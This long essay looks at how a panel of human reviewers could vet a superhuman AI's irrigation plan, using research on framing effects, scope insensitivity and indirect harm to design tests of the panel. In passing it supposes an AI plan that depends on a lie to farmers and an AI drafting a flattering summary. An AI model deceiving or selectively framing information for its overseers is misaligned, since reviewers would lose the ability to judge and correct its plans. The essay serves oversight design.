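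Greene also describes an imaginary rat whose situation is closer to that of the river basin. Its favourite food contains a poison that it cannot detect, which builds up slowly and eventually kills it. Every meal is a reward, so experience teaches the rat to keep eating. In the basin, good harvests would reward farmers and managers for 24 years while the salt moved towards the wells. Each year they would feel more strongly that the irrigation was safe.

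The organisers should not count a panel's unanimous approval of the irrigation schedule as evidence that the drinking water will be safe, because most reviewers have experienced nothing that would make them uneasy about such a schedule. They can help by showing reviewers the forecast of salt in two million people's water, which may trouble them deeply even if the schedule did not. Greene similarly notes that a rat with a map would still die if the map left out the poison, but that it could use this information if someone were able to explain it.

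Giving reviewers more time to think is a weaker remedy, because a reviewer who studied a plan for a week would still bring the same intuitions to it. Greene warns that long deliberation may only produce a compromise between good and bad intuitions, unless the person understands how the bad ones go wrong.

Greene's preferred alternative to intuition, conscious reasoning about consequences, is also less useful here than in his own examples. It requires understanding which actions lead to which results, and nobody can fully follow a superhuman plan. Greene's principle gives the organisers a reason to doubt an intuition about an unfamiliar feature, but the reviewers' reasoning may be no better. The organisers will often do more good by finding something in the plan that the reviewers do understand.

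### New plans and familiar wrongs

An unfamiliar situation can have familiar parts. In *Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?*, Butterfill points out that few people have had to sacrifice one stranger to stop a trolley, but most have experienced trust and betrayal, and have used other people or felt used by them. He does not conclude that intuition about the trolley is reliable. To show that, someone would have to identify all the key parts and show that each is familiar and that combining them adds nothing unfamiliar.

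A new plan may likewise contain familiar wrongs. Greene himself thinks that moral intuition does fairly well with the rules children learn first, against hitting, stealing, lying and breaking promises. Suppose the river plan includes a public announcement that water prices will rise for two years, but its schedule keeps them high for 40. A reviewer who knows no hydrology can still object that the plan depends on lying to farmers.

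Coercion can be harder to see, because it may depend on what a change is for. In one version of the plan, prices rise because water is scarce, and some farmers have to sell their land. In another, the water authority sets prices high enough to make them sell, because it needs their fields to hold floodwater. The same farms might disappear in both versions, but Quinn's argument counts more strongly against the second, and reviewers who have felt used by an employer or landlord may recognise the coercion at once. So the organisers have to tell reviewers what each change is for, as well as what it does.

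Greene's answer is that people recoil from pushing the man because violence nearly always turns out badly, but the footbridge story guarantees a good result. Similarly, a superhuman AI's plan might include a lie that really does produce the best outcome available, and reviewers would then be wrong to stop it.

This could happen, but an AI can't guarantee a result the way a storyteller can. The lie's good outcome would be another of the AI's forecasts, and in a 40-year plan most of that forecast would be untested. People's experience that deception tends to be discovered and destroy trust is evidence about whether the forecast is right. Greene's objection would be stronger if the AI had a long record of correctly predicting how people react to lies, but the organisers could hardly let it build one.

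Looking for familiar wrongs works only if reviewers can see them. The announcement is obviously false once someone compares it with the price schedule, but a reviewer could easily miss the mismatch among 3,000 changes, as auditors can miss signs of fraud. Some terrible outcomes also involve no familiar wrong, since salt can reach the groundwater without anyone lying or making threats.

Even a familiar wrong is harder to judge when it sets one group against another. Greene thinks intuition works well for selfishness within a group and badly for conflicts between groups, because people learn their intuitions from a community that rewards loyalty to itself. Reviewers from the towns downstream may have grown up among people who praised anything that prevented floods, and upland farmers may have learned to see every water charge as theft. Greene would tell both to distrust their intuitions about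 the prices. Dale objects that people disagree about familiar problems too, so disagreement is a poor test of unfamiliarity. Disagreement is still a good reason to include both groups on the panel and ask each what it bases its judgement on.

### Questions to ask about each feature

The organisers can ask four questions about each feature of a plan and each group of reviewers.

1. Have these reviewers dealt with similar cases, under conditions like those the plan would create?
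2. Did they find out quickly and clearly when they were wrong?
3. Did their experience reward them for protecting everyone the feature affects, or only their own side?
4. Does the feature contain a wrong they know from ordinary life, and does the new setting change what makes it wrong?

The table gives answers for the river plan, including the false announcement supposed above.

| Feature | Experience and feedback | Familiar wrong | Weight of intuition |
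|---|---|---|---|
| Water releases from dams | Operators have handled many and see the results within days | None, unless a release sacrifices one village for another | High for operators in the early years |
| New crops | Farmers know the soil and learn the yield each season, but have not grown these crops | None | Moderate after a trial; disgust at a strange crop counts for little |
| Higher water prices | Many people have faced unfair charges, but mostly saw one side | Possibly coercion, depending on the purpose | Substantial on fairness, if both sides take part |
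| False announcement about prices | Everyone has dealt with lies | Deceit | High, once reviewers notice it |
| Salt from year 25 | Most reviewers have none, and results take decades | None | Very low on whether it will happen; substantial on whether the risk is acceptable |

A high weight in the table means only that reviewers have had the chance to learn. They may still respond to a proposal's wording instead of the harm it would cause, and checking for this requires a separate test.

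The last row depends on who is on the panel. Irrigation has already brought salt to the surface in other dry regions, including Australia's Murray–Darling basin, so a hydrologist who has worked there might feel uneasy about a schedule that a court judge would approve. Earlier generations had made the irrigation decisions there, so the hydrologist could see the results without waiting 25 years for each one.

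Organisers can give other reviewers some of the same experience. They can collect the records of old irrigation projects, show a reviewer each one as it stood in year 5, ask for a verdict, and then reveal what had happened by year 30, so that the reviewer gets feedback in minutes. Hogarth and colleagues report that making a learning environment kind improves people's judgements of probability, which is some reason to expect this to help. The records would have to include projects that went well, or reviewers would learn to object to every irrigation project.

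Such training covers only projects that people designed, and the plan would gradually make even good experience out of date. A dam operator's intuition is based on how the river behaves now, but after several hundred changes to dams and crops, the same rainfall may produce a different flood. The organisers should therefore ask the operator the first two questions again at each stage of the plan.

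## Testing whether verdicts follow the harm or its description

Reviewers judge a plan from a description of it, so even a dam operator with 30 years of experience may respond to how the description is written. Organisers can check for this with two tests. In a wording test, they change the wording or order of the description but keep the facts the same, and the verdict should not change. In a size test, they change only the number of people harmed, and the verdict, or at least the strength of the objection, should change.

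Psychologists and economists have run experiments of both types for decades. A *framing effect* is a change in judgement caused by the wording or order of the same facts. If the order alone causes the change, it is called an *order effect*. *Scope insensitivity* means that a judgement barely changes when the number of people or things harmed changes greatly.

### Same facts, different words

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known framing experiment in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 Americans and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 people read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72 per cent chose the first programme. Another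 group of 155 people read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the first programme, although both descriptions of it meant that 200 people would live and 400 would die.

People tended to take the certain result when they read about lives saved and to gamble when they read about deaths. Organisers therefore can't remove the effect of wording by describing every plan by its losses, because this can make reviewers stricter about some plans and more lenient about others. If a plan is certain to leave 2 million people without water and the alternative is an uncertain number of floods, stressing losses should make a veto more likely. If the floods are certain without the plan and the plan carries a small risk of salt, stressing losses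 should make approval more likely.

*Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions* (Petrinovich and O'Neill, 1996) used problems closer to a plan summary. One was the trolley case, in which a bystander can throw a switch to divert the trolley from five people towards one. All participants read the whole story. Some then rated their agreement with throwing the switch, "which will result in" the five being saved, while others rated a version that gave the result as the death of the one. On a scale from −5 to +5, average agreement was +0.65 with the first wording and −0.78 with the second, a modest shift but one from approval to disapproval. Both wordings were true, but each left out half of the outcome, as the summary of a 3,000-part plan easily could.

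The order of the dilemmas mattered less consistently. In a second study, Petrinovich and O'Neill found that it changed people's answers in one series of problems but had no major effect in two others.

Some researchers doubt that the two versions of the disease problem give the same facts. David Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, it is sensible to prefer the certain programme in the first version and the gamble in the second. This reading may explain part of the effect, and organisers can guard against it by writing "exactly" before each number. But an experiment on philosophers suggests that it does not explain the whole effect.

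### Whether expertise or reflection helps

Choosing moral philosophers for the panel may not stop its verdicts from depending on how cases are presented, even though philosophers discuss such cases for a living. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared professional philosophers with two other groups and found order effects of similar size in all three. The order of the cases even affected which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. Of those who read the side-effect cases first, 62 per cent agreed that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect, compared with 46 per cent of those who read the other cases first.

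In a larger follow-up, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone answered two trolley problems and then two problems modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's, one about a disease and one about a nuclear accident. Half were told to reflect, to consider other ways of describing each case, and to wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

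Among the philosophers, 79 per cent chose the gamble when the first disease or accident problem they saw was worded in terms of people dying, and 32 per cent did when it was worded in terms of people being saved. The figures for the other academics were 83 and 43 per cent. People in the reflection group took nearly twice as long, but the wording affected their choices no less. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who already knew about framing effects or claimed expertise in them.

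The second problem gives a reason to doubt Mandel's explanation. Each person now read the opposite wording, and their answers moved towards the typical answers to the wording they had read first. If people were only reading the numbers as minimums, the same wording should have produced the same answers whether they read it first or second.

In the trolley problems, people rated turning the trolley at 3.2 on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad) when they read that case first, and at 4.2 when they had just read about pushing or dropping a man in front of it. The earlier result about principles did not recur, since 59 per cent of philosophers accepted the rule about means with one order and 62 per cent with the other. The effect of order on verdicts is therefore better established than its effect on principles.

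Some order effects are not mistakes. In his lecture notes *Framing Effects*, Stephen Butterfill discusses a theory that considering one dilemma makes people notice something about the causes in another. Similarly, a reviewer who has just read about an irrigation project that ruined the soil may examine the next plan more closely, and with good reason. But if the comparison is relevant, it is relevant for every reviewer, so they should all read about the project before giving a verdict.

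*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a later study by Horvath and Wiegmann, is slightly more favourable to philosophers. It gave moral philosophers and laypeople five scenarios, each with a different irrelevant influence. In one, a man can lure a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Laypeople's answers differed significantly depending on whether the question mentioned the five saved or the one killed, but philosophers' answers did not. The disease wording still affected both groups, however, and across all five scenarios the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that only testing can show which influences an expert will resist.

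Expertise and a pause for reflection therefore give little protection against the kind of wording a plan's summary is likely to contain. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest changing how the choice is presented or training people with feedback, and organisers have some control over both.

### How large the effects are

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment compared a positive with a negative description of the same moral problem. Where different people read the two versions, the average effect was a Cohen's d of 0.50, meaning that the two groups' average answers differed by half a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary.

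That figure is probably too high, because journals tend to publish striking results. McDonald and colleagues noticed that many studies only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. When they added 93 hypothetical studies to stand in for the missing ones, the effect fell to 0.22, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.28.

Suppose that half of all reviewers would veto a plan under one wording, and that the strength of their objections follows a bell curve. Under the other wording, about 59 per cent would veto the same plan if the effect were 0.22, and about 69 per cent if it were 0.50.

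Wording could affect verdicts on some plans much more than the average suggests. Converted to the same scale, Tversky and Kahneman's original result is about 1.2, and the result for Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers is about 1.1. The average for all experiments with the original disease problem was only 0.55, so results vary widely even with identical text. McDonald and colleagues found no significant difference between students and other people, or between problems with and without lives at stake. An organiser therefore can't tell from the panel and the plan how strongly wording will matter.

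### Demaree-Cotton's reply and the single irreversible plan

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of McDonald's co-authors, argued earlier that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without further support. Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, answers that an effect can be real but too small to justify this conclusion. Reliability depends on how likely a person would be to reach a different verdict if only the frame changed.

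Demaree-Cotton uses subtraction to estimate how many people would give the same answer regardless of the order in which they read the cases. In a study by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, a man lies to a buyer about a defect in his car. The buyer is a stranger in one version and a friend in the other. Of the people who read the stranger version first, 88 per cent rated the lie as worse between friends. Of those who read the friend version first, 66 per cent did. The difference is 22 percentage points, so Demaree-Cotton infers that 78 per cent of people would have given the same answer in either order. The average across the published studies in the survey is 80 per cent.

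The figure could be higher for everyday judgements. Demaree-Cotton points out that most of these experiments use strange dilemmas in which the right answer is unclear, and that research outside morality finds weaker framing effects when people hold strong attitudes or are personally involved. A reviewer would presumably reject a plan to poison a village, whatever its wording. The river plan is more like the dilemmas, because reviewers must weigh floods and harvests against water, and few will have a settled opinion about it.

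McDonald and colleagues object to subtracting one percentage from the other, because the difference equals the share of people who change their verdict only if nobody moves against the general trend. Suppose 60 per cent of reviewers stop a plan under one wording and 40 per cent under the other. Those figures would fit 20 per cent changing their verdict, all in the same direction. They would also fit 60 per cent changing one way and 40 per cent the other, in which case every reviewer's verdict depended on the wording. For the lie about the car, the share who would change could be anywhere from 22 to 46 per cent.

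Showing the same people both descriptions of a harm can settle whether their verdicts follow the harm or its description. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, and say that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements. The method can also show whether everyone is swayed now and then or a few people are swayed nearly every time, which Demaree-Cotton leaves open. The difference matters because organisers could replace a few such people but not everyone.

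Demaree-Cotton also leaves out experiments that ask people what they would choose, because choosing an action differs from judging whether it is right. This is reasonable in a debate about moral knowledge, but it excludes Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, where changing the wording shifted people's choices by 50 percentage points. A veto is a choice about what will happen, so the experiments left out of the 80 per cent figure are directly relevant to vetoes.

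Even if the 80 per cent figure is right, it is less reassuring for a veto than for ordinary life. A person who makes thousands of small moral judgements can get some wrong and correct them later, but reviewers decide only once about an irreversible plan. They also usually read the same document, so its wording biases them all in the same direction and their errors do not cancel out.

Majority voting can amplify the effect of wording. If each of nine reviewers has a 40 per cent chance of stopping the plan under one wording and a 60 per cent chance under the other, and they vote independently, the panel has a 27 per cent chance of stopping it under the first wording and a 73 per cent chance under the second. The gap between the two wordings more than doubles. With 101 reviewers, the panel's chances would be about 2 and 98 per cent, because adding reviewers averages out random disagreement but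 not the effect of the wording.

Several features of a plan's presentation can also affect a verdict at once. If changing the wording, the order or the choice of alternatives each independently left a verdict the same 80 per cent of the time, about half of all verdicts would stay the same through all three changes, since 0.8³ is 0.51. Demaree-Cotton notes that nobody had yet studied how such influences combine, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

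Finally, a change in wording can alter how strongly people feel about a verdict without changing the verdict itself. Andow (2016) makes this point in *Reliable but not home free?*, a reply to Demaree-Cotton. A reviewer may object to a plan under both wordings, but strongly under one and weakly under the other. Organisers have to decide how strong an objection must be to stop a plan, so they should record the strength of each objection as well as the verdict.

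### Same words, different numbers

In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much their households would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered ponds of waste oil. Some people read that 2,000 birds died each year, others 20,000 and others 200,000. Their average offers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively, so a hundredfold increase in deaths hardly changed the amount people would pay.

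In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997), the economist Richard Carson disputed the general lesson. He reviewed other surveys that had varied the size of a benefit and found that in most of them people offered to pay more for a larger benefit. He blamed many of the failures on vague descriptions and hasty interviews. The bird survey had a weakness of this kind. It also told people what share of all the birds was at risk, and even the largest number was only about 2 per cent, so someone who looked at the shares would have seen three small problems of about the same size.

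Reviewers who have a detailed document and a week to read it are more like the respondents in Carson's better surveys than like shoppers answering an interviewer. But people can offer more money for a larger benefit and still not offer enough. Similarly, a panel could pass Carson's test by judging 2 million victims only slightly worse than 2,000, and its judgement would be of little use.

Experiments on how people value lives have had mixed results. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) asked people to rate aid that would save 4,500 refugees. People judged the aid more beneficial when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. In another study, the researchers asked how many lives a medical treatment would have to save to deserve a fixed sum of money. People's answers were far higher when the disease threatened more people.

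Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, tried to repeat the work. FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, records the overall outcome as mixed. Three attempts to repeat the refugee study failed, and people instead gave more weight to the same 4,500 lives when more people were at risk.

For an organiser, the reversal is as much of a problem as the original result. The number of people saved was the same in both camps, so a difference in either direction means the background figure affected the verdict. If the direction is unpredictable, nobody can correct for it in advance. In the river plan, 2 million people are a tenth of the basin's population but would be less than 1 per cent of a country of 300 million. Switching between these totals in a document could change the verdict even though the harm is the same,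 so the organisers should use one total throughout.

Paul Slovic, who co-wrote the refugee study, still thinks that people's feelings don't keep up with the number of lives at risk. In *Valuing life* (2024), he argues that people value a single life highly when it is the only one at risk, but that the same life loses its value when it is one of many in a larger tragedy.

An article from the British Academy describes a model of why this might happen. In this model, people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have come across, and most deadly events kill few people. Suppose a reviewer remembers ten disasters, which killed 3, 10, 40, 150, 600, 1,500, 9,000, 50,000, 250,000 and 1 million people. A disaster that kills 20 is worse than two of them, one that kills 2,000 is worse than six, and one that kills 200,000 is worse than eight. The first 1,980 additional deaths move the disaster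 up four places, and the next 198,000 move it up only two. The model also predicts that people in countries used to mass deaths will react differently from people elsewhere, so reviewers from different places may disagree about a large harm because they remember different disasters.

One popular remedy is to describe a single victim. In a 2007 study by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic, people gave more to one named child than to a cause described only with statistics, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the study with about a thousand people and hypothetical donations, and didn't find the effect. Hypothetical gifts may move people less than real ones, but reviewers judging a plan for year 25 are also far removed from any actual victim. Adding one person's story to the document may therefore not make them take the other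 1,999,999 more seriously.

### Comparing options side by side

A number is hard to judge without another to compare it with. The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed this in 1996 with two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries that looked new and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one of them offered about $24 for the new-looking dictionary and $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered about $19 and $27 respectively.

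Hsee's explanation is that most people do not know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. When people see the dictionaries side by side, they can easily judge the number of entries and give it more weight. The same could apply to a reviewer who reads that 200,000 people will lose their water. The reviewer would know that this is bad, but might not grasp how bad until they compared it with, say, a plan that harms 2,000 people.

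Moral judgements also depend on whether people consider acts separately or together. *Moral preference reversals*, by Justin Landy and colleagues, reports six studies with 719 people. When people judged the acts separately, killing one person directly to save many seemed worse to them than killing one person indirectly, through some mechanism, to save a few. The order reversed when people judged the two acts together.

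Comparison led people to give more weight to the number saved, which is encouraging for anyone who wants numbers to count, but less weight to how directly the victims were killed. The second effect is a drawback, because an intuitive veto exists partly to register things that are hard to count, such as deceit or coercion. A reviewer who sees the victims of several plans tabulated side by side could focus on the numbers and forget that one plan depends on forcing farmers off their land. Reviewers should therefore give a verdict on the plan alone first, then see the comparison and explain any change. The organisers should keep both verdicts.

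Whoever chooses the comparison can influence people's verdicts. The river plan looks mild next to one that deprives 15 million people of their water. Butterfill's notes mention a study in which philosophers more readily endorsed killing one person to save nine when they had five alternatives than when they had six. Organisers can reduce the problem by choosing the comparisons before they see a plan. These should include what would happen without the plan and the closest version of the plan that avoids the harm.

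### Both tests for the river plan

Both tests measure how reviewers respond to a harm they have read about, so they need a version of the river plan in which the salt is known. The table gives the sentences that change, and the rest of the plan stays the same. The tests cannot show whether reviewers would notice a harm that the document leaves out.

| Test | What reviewers read about year 25 | What should happen |
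|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Of the basin's 20 million inhabitants, exactly 18 million keep their drinking water." | The same verdict as for the next version |
| Wording | "Of the basin's 20 million inhabitants, exactly 2 million lose their drinking water." | The same verdict as for the previous version |
| Size | "Of the basin's 20 million inhabitants, exactly 2,000 lose their drinking water." | The weakest objection |
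| Size | The same sentence with 200,000 | A clearly stronger objection |
| Size | The same sentence with 2 million | The strongest objection |

All five versions should say that nobody can bring in replacement water. Tankers might supply 2,000 people but not 2 million, so without this sentence a reviewer could reasonably treat the small harm as repairable. In the wording test, some reviewers should read about the harvests first and others about the lost water first.

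The obvious wording test, which gives each version to different people, needs far more people than a panel has. To detect a difference between 60 and 40 per cent reliably, the organisers would need about 97 people per version. They can test a large group of similar people to find out whether a document is safe to use, but they would learn little about nine particular reviewers.

To test the panel itself, the same reviewers have to read plans twice, some weeks apart. The organisers could prepare 30 practice plans for other basins, so that nobody recognises the river plan when it arrives. On the second reading, 15 of the plans have new wording and 15 are unchanged. The unchanged plans matter because people also change their minds for no visible reason. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) points out that researchers have rather neglected this instability. Nine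 reviewers would give 135 pairs of verdicts for each type of plan. If verdicts change in 8 per cent of the unchanged pairs and 20 per cent of the reworded pairs, the wording probably accounts for the difference of about 12 percentage points. The organisers should also check the direction of the changes, since a framing effect, unlike random change, mostly shifts verdicts one way.

For the size test, the organisers need an answer that can keep changing as the harm grows, rather than a yes or no. A reviewer who would stop the plan to protect 2,000 people will also stop it to protect 2 million, and giving the same verdict twice would look like insensitivity to size, even though it is reasonable. The organisers could ask, "If 100,000 basins adopted a plan like this, how many could suffer this harm before you would stop the plan?"

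Suppose a reviewer answers 1,000 for the version in which 2,000 people lose their water. That is a chance of one in a hundred, or an average of 20 victims per basin. To accept the same average harm in the other versions, the reviewer would have to answer 10 for 200,000 people and 1 for 2 million. A reviewer who answered 1,000 every time would accept an average of 20,000 victims per basin in the largest case.

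Reviewers do not have to follow this arithmetic exactly. One reviewer might think that a region can absorb the loss of a few villages but not of a whole city, and so give even lower answers than the arithmetic implies for the larger harms. Another might think that taking water from anyone for other people's harvests is already so wrong that the number of victims matters less. Both can defend their answers, but it is hard to defend an answer that stays the same while the harm grows a thousandfold. The organisers should decide beforehand how far the answers have to fall. A tenfold fall between 2,000 and 2 million victims would be a lenient minimum.

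The size test should be run twice, first with each reviewer reading one version and then with every reviewer comparing all three. The separate readings resemble a real review, in which reviewers see only one plan. The comparison shows whether reviewers can use the numbers at all.

### Results that should disqualify a panel

A bad result may come from the document rather than the panel. Most professional philosophers would probably fail the wording test if each saw only one version, so replacing the panel may achieve nothing. The organisers should first change the presentation and test again.

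| Result | What the organisers should do |
|---|---|
| Rewording changes verdicts much more often than rereading does | Put both wordings in the document and retest; disqualify the panel if the gap remains |
| A few reviewers account for most of the changes | Replace those reviewers |
| The acceptable risk falls with size only when reviewers see the versions together | Keep the panel and always supply comparisons |
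| The acceptable risk stays level even when reviewers see the versions together | Disqualify the panel from weighing large harms |
| Reviewers accept a higher risk for more victims | Check that they understood the question; if they did, disqualify the panel |

A document with both wordings would say that 18 million people keep their water and 2 million lose it. This prevents whoever drafts the summary, including an AI, from choosing the more flattering half. It may not remove the effect of wording, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants still leaned towards the wording they had seen first. Half of the reviewers should therefore read about the 2 million first. If the two halves of the panel disagree, the organisers will know that the order may be the reason.

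Sometimes retesting will not help. Butterfill quotes Kahneman's suggestion that in some cases "our moral intuitions are about descriptions, not about substance", so that people have no true preference apart from the framing. He thinks there is too little evidence to say whether this holds for moral judgements. If a panel's verdict still changes with the wording after everyone has read both versions and discussed them, the organisers should act as if Kahneman were right about that plan and treat the panel as having no verdict. If the plan is irreversible, that is a reason to wait, because a lack of objection would not be evidence about the harm.

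A panel that fails the size test can still be useful, because its members may recognise a lie to farmers at once, whether it deceives 2,000 people or 2 million. But they should no longer decide how much harm a benefit can justify. The organisers could instead set a limit on how many people may lose their water.

Some reviewers will say that no risk is acceptable, whatever the number. The size test cannot score this answer, because a reviewer with a strict principle and one who ignores numbers would both give answers that don't change with the number. A reviewer who means it would have to stop every plan that puts anyone's water at the slightest risk, including the good ones. That reviewer would also pass the wording test perfectly, as would one who approved everything. The organisers can identify both by counting how many harmful plans and how many good plans each reviewer stops.

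## Tracing harms that lie several causal steps away

In the wording and size tests, reviewers read that people lose their drinking water. In a real review, someone first has to work out that new irrigation could cause this loss 25 years later. Reviewers may fail to foresee the harm, or they may foresee it but object less because it is indirect. Organisers need to know which failure has occurred, because explaining how salt moves helps with the first but may do little about the second.

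### Harms that reviewers do not foresee

Salt builds up in a river basin when more of it arrives than leaves. People often misjudge such build-ups, even when they have all the facts they need. Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007), in *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, tested 212 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The students read a description of the climate system from the UN climate panel's summary for non-specialists. They also learned that human activity was adding carbon dioxide to the air about twice as fast as oceans and plants were removing it. They then saw a graph in which the amount of carbon dioxide in the air rises slowly and levels off by 2100, and sketched the emissions and removal that would produce it.

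The amount levels off only when emissions equal removal, just as a bath stops filling when water drains as fast as it runs in. But 84 per cent of the students drew curves that broke this rule. Nearly two-thirds thought the amount could level off while emissions stayed above removal. A typical answer copied the shape of the graph, showing emissions that rose and then levelled off. Three-fifths of the students had degrees in science, engineering or mathematics.

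People misjudge delays as well. An earlier paper by Sterman and Booth Sweeney, *Public Understanding of Global Warming*, reports that many people expect temperatures to peak and fall as soon as emissions do. Someone who believes this can reasonably decide to wait and see, because they would expect to have time to act after the damage appeared.

Both mistakes would matter in the river basin. Suppose irrigation brings 1 million tonnes of salt a year into the ground and drainage carries 600,000 tonnes out. The ground gains 400,000 tonnes a year and holds an extra 10 million tonnes by year 25, when the well water becomes undrinkable. Reviewers who read that the inflow is constant may assume that the amount of salt in the ground is constant too. If somebody notices the problem in year 15 and cuts the inflow by a quarter, the ground still gains 150,000 tonnes a year, and the well water becomes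 undrinkable in about year 42. The plan ends in year 40, so its revised forecast would show safe water throughout.

Some researchers blame the test more than the people who take it, as in the paper *Stock-flow failure can be explained by task format*. If they are right, organisers could prevent many errors by presenting build-ups differently. But a clearer format would not supply a part of the causal chain that a person has left out. In *'Out into space?'*, Sterner, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten Swedish students of engineering mathematics about carbon dioxide. Eight balanced emissions and removal in the graph task. Yet when the students drew their own diagrams of what affects the amount in the air, only three included the oceans, which account for about half of short-term removal. One thought that emissions escape into space. A reviewer could likewise forget one of the places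 salt can go and still do the rest of the arithmetic correctly.

Effects can also feed back on one another. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner studied this by having people govern simulated societies. In one simulation, which he describes in *The Logic of Failure*, 12 people each ran an imaginary East African region called Tanaland for ten simulated years, with unlimited authority and six opportunities to intervene. A typical player improved medical care and the food supply, and life got better for several years. But the food supply grew by roughly the same amount each year, while the population grew by a percentage of its size, and a famine began in the eighth year. In another simulation, players drilled wells for herders and their cattle, and later discovered that the groundwater was running out.

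In a larger study, 48 people each served as mayor of a simulated town. The successful mayors asked more often why things happened, while the unsuccessful ones were more likely to ask only what had happened. This correlation does not prove that asking why made the mayors successful. Dörner's players could also see the results of one decision before they made the next, which reviewers of a 40-year plan cannot do.

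Discussion in small groups seems to help. Xie, Hurlstone and Walker (2018), in *Correct Me if I'm Wrong*, gave 141 people at an Australian university a version of the carbon dioxide task in which they chose one of four graphs. Working alone, 44 per cent chose correctly. Some then spent ten minutes reconsidering by themselves, with instructions to question their assumptions. Four-fifths of them wrote nothing, and their success rate did not change. Others read three other people's answers and explanations and discussed them in an online chat. Of these participants, 41 per cent had been right at first, but 75 per cent of the groups agreed on the right graph. Two groups did so although none of their members had chosen it at first.

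The task has one correct answer, and a person who understands it can show the others why it is correct. Discussion should therefore help reviewers trace where the salt goes. There is less reason to expect it to improve their moral verdict, because nobody can prove to the others that a moral verdict is correct.

### Harms that seem less wrong because they are indirect

In 2002 the psychologists Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron reported that people judge a harm less severely when it is a by-product of an action. In one scenario, an official breaks the rules to stop a former alcoholic from getting the next donated liver, either by lowering the man's priority score by 20 points or by raising everyone else's by 20 points. In another, a zookeeper has to save 200 species from a parasite. The zookeeper can painlessly poison the animals in which the parasite breeds, which makes five species extinct,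 or poison the parasite, which also makes five species extinct as a side effect. People tended to judge the direct options, lowering the man's score and poisoning the animals, as worse, though the results were the same.

On average, Royzman and Baron's 54 participants judged direct harm worse than indirect harm, with answers 0.70 standard deviations from neutral. Ziano, Wang and colleagues (2021) repeated the liver and zoo scenarios in *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* and found weaker effects in the same direction. The effects for the liver and zoo scenarios were, respectively, 0.55 and 0.41 among 46 students in Hong Kong, and 0.24 and 0.36 among 314 Americans. The American figures for the liver scenario imply that about 55 per cent of people saw no moral difference, 30 per cent thought the direct method worse, and 15 per cent thought the indirect method worse. A panel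 of nine would probably include a few people who judge indirect harm more leniently, but they might well be a minority.

The effect also appears when one party harms people through another. *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (Paharia, Kassam and colleagues, 2009) described a company that makes a cancer drug and sells it for $3 a pill. Some participants read that the company raised the price to $9. Others read that it sold the rights to a smaller company, which raised the price to $15. The first group rated the original company's behaviour 6.85 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is very unethical. The second group rated it 5.05, although patients paid more. People who read about both cases judged the sale worse. The same reversal appeared in stories about toxic land and air pollution.

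One explanation is that the original company may not have known the buyer would raise the price. To test this, Paharia and colleagues set the final price at $9 in every version of the story and showed each of 518 people one version. The direct price rise scored 7.45 and the sale 5.85. The sale scored 6.35 when participants read that the company knew the price would rise. When the company kept control and hired the other firm to sell the drug at $9, the score was 6.62, still below the direct price rise. In a smaller experiment, 43 people rated all four versions together. Hiring the other firm and selling with knowledge of the price rise then scored about the same as raising the price directly, and only the sale without stated knowledge seemed less wrong.

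Comparing the options is not a complete remedy, because Royzman and Baron's participants also saw both side by side and still tended to prefer the indirect one. Asking about motives may also help. In a further experiment by Paharia and colleagues, people who first considered whether the company had sold the drug to avoid bad publicity rated the sale at 5.42, while those who considered this only after rating the sale gave it 4.40.

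An AI's plan for a river basin would take effect almost entirely through people's actions. If the plan calls for selling the irrigation canals to a private company, and the company then triples its charges, reviewers may blame the company and approve the plan. Organisers should therefore ask reviewers why the plan needs the company before asking them for a verdict.

Leniency towards indirect harm can be reasonable. In three experiments with 1,302 people, *A Causal Proximity Effect in Moral Judgment* varied the number of steps between an action and a harm and the strength of each link. People judged more leniently when the chain was longer or its links were weaker, mainly because the harm seemed harder to foresee. The effects were small once the experiments controlled for other differences between the cases. *The role of causal representations in moral judgment*, a thesis, explains that people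 see a chain as a weaker connection than a direct cause, and so assume that the person acting was less able to foresee the result. Engelmann and Waldmann (2022), in *How causal structure, causal strength, and foreseeability affect moral judgments*, also treat the structure of a chain and the strength of its links as separate influences.

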